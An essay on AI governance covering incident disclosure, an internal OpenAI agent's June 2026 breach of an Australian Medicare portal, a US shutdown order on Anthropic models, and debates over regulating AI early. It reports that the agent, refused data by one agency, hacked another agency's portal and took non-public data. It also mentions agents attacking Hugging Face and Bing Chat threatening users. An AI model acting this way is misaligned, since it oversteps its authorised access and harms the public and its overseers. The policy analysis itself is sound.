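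PNNL's description better fits a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it behaves responsibly. Toner and Fist give the American example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects online companies that meet conditions such as removing infringing material when notified. Coordinated disclosure is a closely related approach, in which whoever finds a flaw tells a coordinator, who warns the people who can defend against it before the public finds out.

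The real Vulnerabilities Equities Process is still a useful comparison for a different problem. If governments build the testing capacity the report recommends, they will find flaws in models that the developers have missed. An intelligence agency might then want to keep a jailbreak secret to use it against a foreign government that relies on the same model. A rule that favours disclosure could settle whether to reveal the flaw, whereas more reporting by companies or reduced liability would not.

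PNNL also acknowledges that nobody knows how to patch an AI system the way they patch software. A software flaw often comes from identifiable lines of code, and it is gone once a programmer corrects them and users install the update. Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI* explains that a model's flaw usually arises from the interaction of its training data and training algorithm. The flaw may appear only in some settings, and removing it may mean retraining, which is slow and usually takes the model out of service.

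CSET's *Securing AI* adds that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly, and are either expensive or significantly reduce performance. It recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations, such as restricting who can use a model, over patches. Publishing a software flaw is fairly safe once most users have the fix, but publishing a model's flaw could help attackers for as long as the model is in use. It therefore makes more sense to disclose a model's flaw early to a regulator and the affected developers than to everyone.

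More reporting does little good if the recipients can't keep up, and even flaws in ordinary software are now hard to fix as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic used AI to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. By 22 May, the maintainers had patched 75, or about 14%, and several had asked the company to slow down.

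### The Medicare breach

CSET recommends that governments and developers consider crisis plans for AI accidents, and that developers have clear protocols for telling the authorities about threats. A breach in Australia in June 2026 tested both recommendations. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get restricted data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

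The timeline below uses Australian time and draws mainly on documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The later steps come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
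|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
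| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The longest part of the delay was the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found by reviewing billions of past agent runs. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew of the incident but had not told Australia. Under a 72-hour rule that started on discovery, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. It also apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

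The remaining 14 days passed while the warning was with the Australian government. OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for tips from the public, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Each side could easily have named a contact. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) had already identified both problems more generally: organisations detect AI incidents too late, and the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

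A law like New York's would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach, even though the breach was the kind of early warning a regulator would want. Under the act, a catastrophic risk involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach apparently hurt nobody.

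Australia is considering a broader rule. Its government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One is to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. This would cover the Medicare breach, but it could also generate many minor reports that someone would have to read carefully.

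### Eighteen days without two models

The US government acted much faster in a case that month, but with little explanation. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week but had already restricted access to Mythos 5, the more capable model, over fears of cyberattacks. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company switched both off worldwide and called the order disproportionate. The ban lasted about 18 days. The administration had lifted it by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

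According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said that the order did not specify the national security concerns behind it. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the ban averted a serious danger or was a false alarm.

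A crisis plan could have settled in advance who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, whether a narrower restriction would do, and what conditions must be met to lift the ban. The June order came ten days after Trump set up the voluntary review, which is meant to catch such concerns before release. A problem found during that review might have delayed a launch, but the order cut off people who were already using the models.

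## The dispute over governing AI risks in advance

Governments had to decide when to regulate new technologies long before frontier AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why both early and late regulation tend to disappoint, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

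A technology gets harder to control mainly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how institutions adapt to it, and how groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct regulation. For instance, a hospital that has reorganised its record-keeping around an AI model will resist a rule that withdraws the model. Some steps are also irreversible. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied its weights.

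The roundtable's argument depends on an unstated premise that early measures work better than late ones. Control becomes harder over time, which supports the premise, but the lack of knowledge early on counts against it.

Collingridge's own answer relied less on better forecasts than on decisions that could later be corrected. He wanted people to keep several technical options open and to choose technologies that tolerate mistakes. Many small units, for example, make it easier to change course than a few very large ones. Applied to AI, his advice would favour a reporting rule that a legislature can repeal and discourage a government from depending on a single model. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of his work.

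### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance is an attempt to act despite the dilemma. David Guston, who developed the idea at a centre for the study of nanotechnology at Arizona State University, defines it in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He wanted to open up options such as licences, liability rules and codes of conduct, which lie between going ahead regardless and banning a technology. The approach combines foresight, public engagement and integration.

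Foresight here means working through several plausible futures, which Guston distinguishes from prediction. His centre wrote short scenes of possible nanotechnologies, had scientists check them for technical errors, and used them to prompt discussion. It also ran scenario workshops with laboratories. One laboratory was designing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and its researchers changed the focus of their work as a result of the workshops.

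Engagement brings in the public while a technology is still taking shape. In spring 2008 the centre held a National Citizens' Technology Forum, where lay people in six places in the United States deliberated about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Guston thought the forum showed that ordinary citizens can reach discerning judgments about an emerging technology, though he acknowledged concerns about its online component and how much it demanded of participants.

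Integration has social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers. One project coordinated 20 laboratory studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia, and found that the scientists typically became more reflective and changed some of their practices. Guston argues that the three activities depend on each other. For instance, citizens need scenarios to discuss, and scientists need to hear what citizens value. His evidence comes largely from his own centre's programmes and concerns changes in research and attitudes. It is much harder to establish whether any of this prevented harm.

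*Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), a later article by Guston, addresses three criticisms: that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that working so closely with scientists makes the approach complicit in their hubris. The last criticism is also fairly strong when applied to a roundtable that an AI developer co-hosted.

The roundtable shared this tradition's interest in foresight and preparation. The crisis plans that CSET recommends, for example, would build capacity before anyone needs it. But the roundtable's foresight was narrower than Guston's, because the five augmentations mostly describe one path of development. The hockey metaphor encourages this narrowness, since it involves a single puck whose course a good player can read. RAND's *Policymaking Needs to Get Ahead of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the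 same metaphor and adds that the player must know the puck's direction and speed. It also describes methods for when nobody knows them, such as robust decision-making, which is closer to what Guston meant because it is a search for policies that perform well across many plausible futures.

The roundtable was a private meeting of ten specialists, with no public engagement. Experts are the right people to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority on how long to delay a useful product to reduce that risk, because that is partly a question of values.

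### The case for stronger evidence

Policymakers who act on weak evidence may adopt wasteful or mistaken measures, while those who wait for strong evidence may act too late. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Its 2026 edition describes both risks but does not recommend a particular policy.

A 2024 opinion article in Fortune argues for waiting. It recalls that many people considered OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. It also notes that feared election deepfakes had not materialised in any meaningful way. It calls for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. If a search engine gives a criminal the same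 instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero.

People who hold this position reject the premise that speculative evidence of severe harm is enough to act on. The false alarms are a fair reason to be somewhat more skeptical of the next one. But the fact that a weak model caused no harm is little evidence about what a much stronger one will do, and the claim about security threats is harder to defend now that AI agents have attacked Hugging Face.

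Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to publish and researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

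Casper and colleagues' central distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

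Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had nine of the measures in place and five more in part. The United States and Britain each had only one, a government AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. They see that measure as a way to counter the fear of lawsuits, and cite legal advice that warns engineers not to describe a design flaw in an email.

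Their paper considers the objections that the 15 measures would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. It answers the first by saying that leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding measures. It says heavier regulation would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This answer is good for registration but weaker for a compulsory outside audit, which could delay a product if the law required it before release.

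Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. This comparison is less convincing than the rest of their case. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it, whereas in 2025 there was little evidence of catastrophic harm from AI. Their other example, the ozone layer, fits better because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it.

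The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose 2024 article Casper and colleagues criticise, demand a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". They too call for registration and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a particular role. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) takes a similar position. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on the grounds that AI rules needed an empirical basis. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's leaders, was also one of Bommasani's co-authors. The report counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm, so a government can meet a demand for evidence before anyone gets hurt.

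### When delay multiplies the damage

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, defend the premise that early measures work better. They treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small failure can spread from one to the next. The harm from delay therefore often multiplies, while the burden of early precautions often only adds up. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials also know least about it.

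Suppose, for example, that a fault in a widely used AI system has caused $1 million of damage, and that guardrails to stop any further damage would cost $10 million a week.

| Weeks | Total damage if it doubles weekly | Total damage if it grows by $1 million a week | Total cost of guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $32 million | $6 million | $50 million |
| 10 | $1,024 million | $11 million | $100 million |

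The guardrails are worth their cost from the sixth week on if the damage keeps doubling, but never if it grows steadily. If there is only a 10% chance that the fault is real, the expected damage from doubling takes about ten weeks to reach that cost.

Kolt and colleagues therefore recommend sometimes acting on incomplete information, for instance by tightening a safety standard after interim test results. They limit the argument to systems whose failures can spread, and say that a system with few connections to others probably poses less severe risks. They also want rules that adapt, though such rules are also easy to revoke. One of their examples of an adaptable framework was the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

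The precautionary principle holds that regulators may act before they have conclusive proof of harm. Critics object that it ignores the benefits society gives up when they do. Kolt and colleagues reply that a cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution when harm multiplies. But the benefits of a technology can also multiply if each advance makes the next one easier, so their argument is much stronger for guardrails on a particular system than for slowing AI as a whole.

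### Resilience and continued progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that rapid advances in AI capability will soon change society just as rapidly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They prefer strengthening society's defences against many kinds of harm (resilience) to controlling who may have a powerful model. In an earlier book, which Casper and colleagues quote, they called estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them.

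A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that people can misuse AI but argues that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium.

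This is a strong argument against long-term control of access to models but a weaker one against preparation, because many forms of resilience, such as stockpiling protective equipment, take years and have to begin before an attack. The slow spread of AI through the economy also does not protect against an accident inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had to adopt anything.

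Daniel Castro argues against slowing AI development in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in September 2026. He was responding to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Castro says no such number has an empirical basis. He describes a chain of five conditions: AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain enough autonomy and resources, escape human efforts to contain it, and overcome every remaining obstacle.

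Simple arithmetic, which Castro does not give, shows how hard it is for all five conditions to hold. For the combined probability to be 10%, each condition must have a probability of about 63% on average, given that the earlier ones hold (0.63^5 ≈ 0.10). At 50% each, the combined probability is about 3%. But the conditions are related, because a vastly more capable system would also be harder to contain, so multiplying five modest guesses made separately would understate the risk.

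Castro compares warnings that AI could cause human extinction with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had good reason to dismiss that fear, because cosmic rays had produced more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, but nobody has comparable evidence that AI is safe.

Castro most clearly rejects the premise that extinction is plausible enough to guide policy. He also doubts that slowing down would work, because more capable AI could give researchers better tools for finding flaws and testing safeguards. But he calls fraud, cyberattacks and unexpected behaviour by AI agents real risks, and he supports testing, monitoring and better containment. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises an earlier article in which he favoured incident monitoring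 and audits over a ban. Castro could accept much of the roundtable's programme while opposing a slowdown, because the roundtable's case did not depend on extinction.

### Who benefits from early rules

Another objection is that early rules may favour the companies that help to write them, the regulatory capture that Toner and Fist warned about. Governments that regulate early depend heavily on developers' advice, which challenges the premise that early measures work better than late ones. Even a well-meant rule can favour large companies. Paperwork costing $1 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 10% at one with $10 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, as New York did for its heavier duties, but the largest companies can still shape rules to suit their own methods.

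According to a commentary in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, if the government reviews models by unclear standards, approval may depend at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety. Published criteria and reviewers with no ties to the developers would help prevent this.

Companies can also gain from delay. Casper and colleagues found that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. Readers should have known about these interests, though they do not make the article wrong, just as Google DeepMind's role does not make the roundtable wrong.

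### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, the 2023 report's first author, later became more specific about what acting early should mean. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she rejects the idea of permanently keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. The most advanced model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop only a couple of years later. To keep controlling a fixed level of ability, a government would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

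Toner calls the gap between the two dates an adaptation buffer. During this time a society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare its defences. If, hypothetically, a dangerous capability cost $100 million at first and the price fell tenfold each year, a criminal group with $1 million could afford it after two years, and an individual with $10,000 after four.

Toner argues that companies can make the buffer last longer by delaying the open release of new capabilities. Better forecasting and testing would also lengthen it, by revealing the danger sooner. She suggests using the time, for example, to help power grid operators improve their security and, against biological threats, to screen orders for synthetic DNA and develop broader vaccines. She stresses that these are sketches and that she is not an expert in either field.

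The idea partly resolves the Collingridge dilemma, because people have a few years when they know about the danger and can still limit its effects. It also narrows the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, since both sides prefer resilience to permanent restriction. But Toner is less confident than they are that the time will be enough. In her essay, she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If that buffer lasts only a couple of years, most of it had passed by December 2026.

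Toner warns that this strategy could be too slow to keep up with AI progress and does not address AI systems that escape human control. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents were already running inside OpenAI, so defenders had no period in which the capability existed but nobody dangerous had it. According to CSET, Toner called in an op-ed about the attack for oversight to go beyond pre-release testing and cover the advanced systems that companies use internally.

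Toner also takes the critics of AI safety seriously in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), which borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis. Roughly, dynamism means trusting open-ended experiment, and stasis means trying to control where change leads. Toner recommends the distinction as a clearer way to criticise controversial safety proposals.

### When new evidence may not settle the question

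In July 2025, CSET held a workshop on whether AI could take over the research that improves AI. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants disagreed widely about how likely this was to cause a runaway acceleration, but broadly agreed that such an acceleration was possible and warranted preparation now. The group was more mixed than the 2023 roundtable, and included both Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

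Participants used different models of how research works. In one, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and progress explodes. In another, AI takes over more of the work, but the gains shrink and progress levels off. In a third, the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace, however fast the rest becomes. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new kinds of work for people.

These models make it hard to learn from events, because each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more coding, those who expect fast progress see the start of an acceleration, and sceptics see AI finishing the easy tasks before progress stalls.

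How much evidence a policymaker must wait for depends on how much the two sides' predictions differ. Suppose a policymaker thinks a runaway acceleration has a 10% chance and will act once that chance reaches 90%. If each new piece of evidence is three times as likely under acceleration as under a plateau, four independent pieces are enough, because they multiply the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. If each piece is only 1.2 times as likely, the policymaker needs about 24. If both sides predict the same observations, making those observations won't change the policymaker's estimate, however many there are.

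Waiting is therefore useful only if new evidence can distinguish between the possibilities in time to act. The workshop's findings suggest that it may not, at least for runaway acceleration. This weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't justify drastic action, because the evidence for an extreme danger is equally unclear. This uncertainty favours measures that make sense whichever side is right, such as emergency plans and defences against cyberattack. Participants did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

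They were most interested in transparency, including indicators such as how far companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. But some participants with government experience valued what companies already told officials informally, and strict legal duties could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear. Casper and colleagues describe process rules as having little downside, but they do not account for this risk.

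The workshop's list of indicators included the impressions of researchers inside AI companies, which have since become much more striking. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They said their companies were close to fully automating AI research. These employees are well placed to judge how much of the work AI can do, so their statement is serious evidence on that question, but it is weaker evidence about whether progress will then accelerate or level off, because gains could shrink even with full automation.
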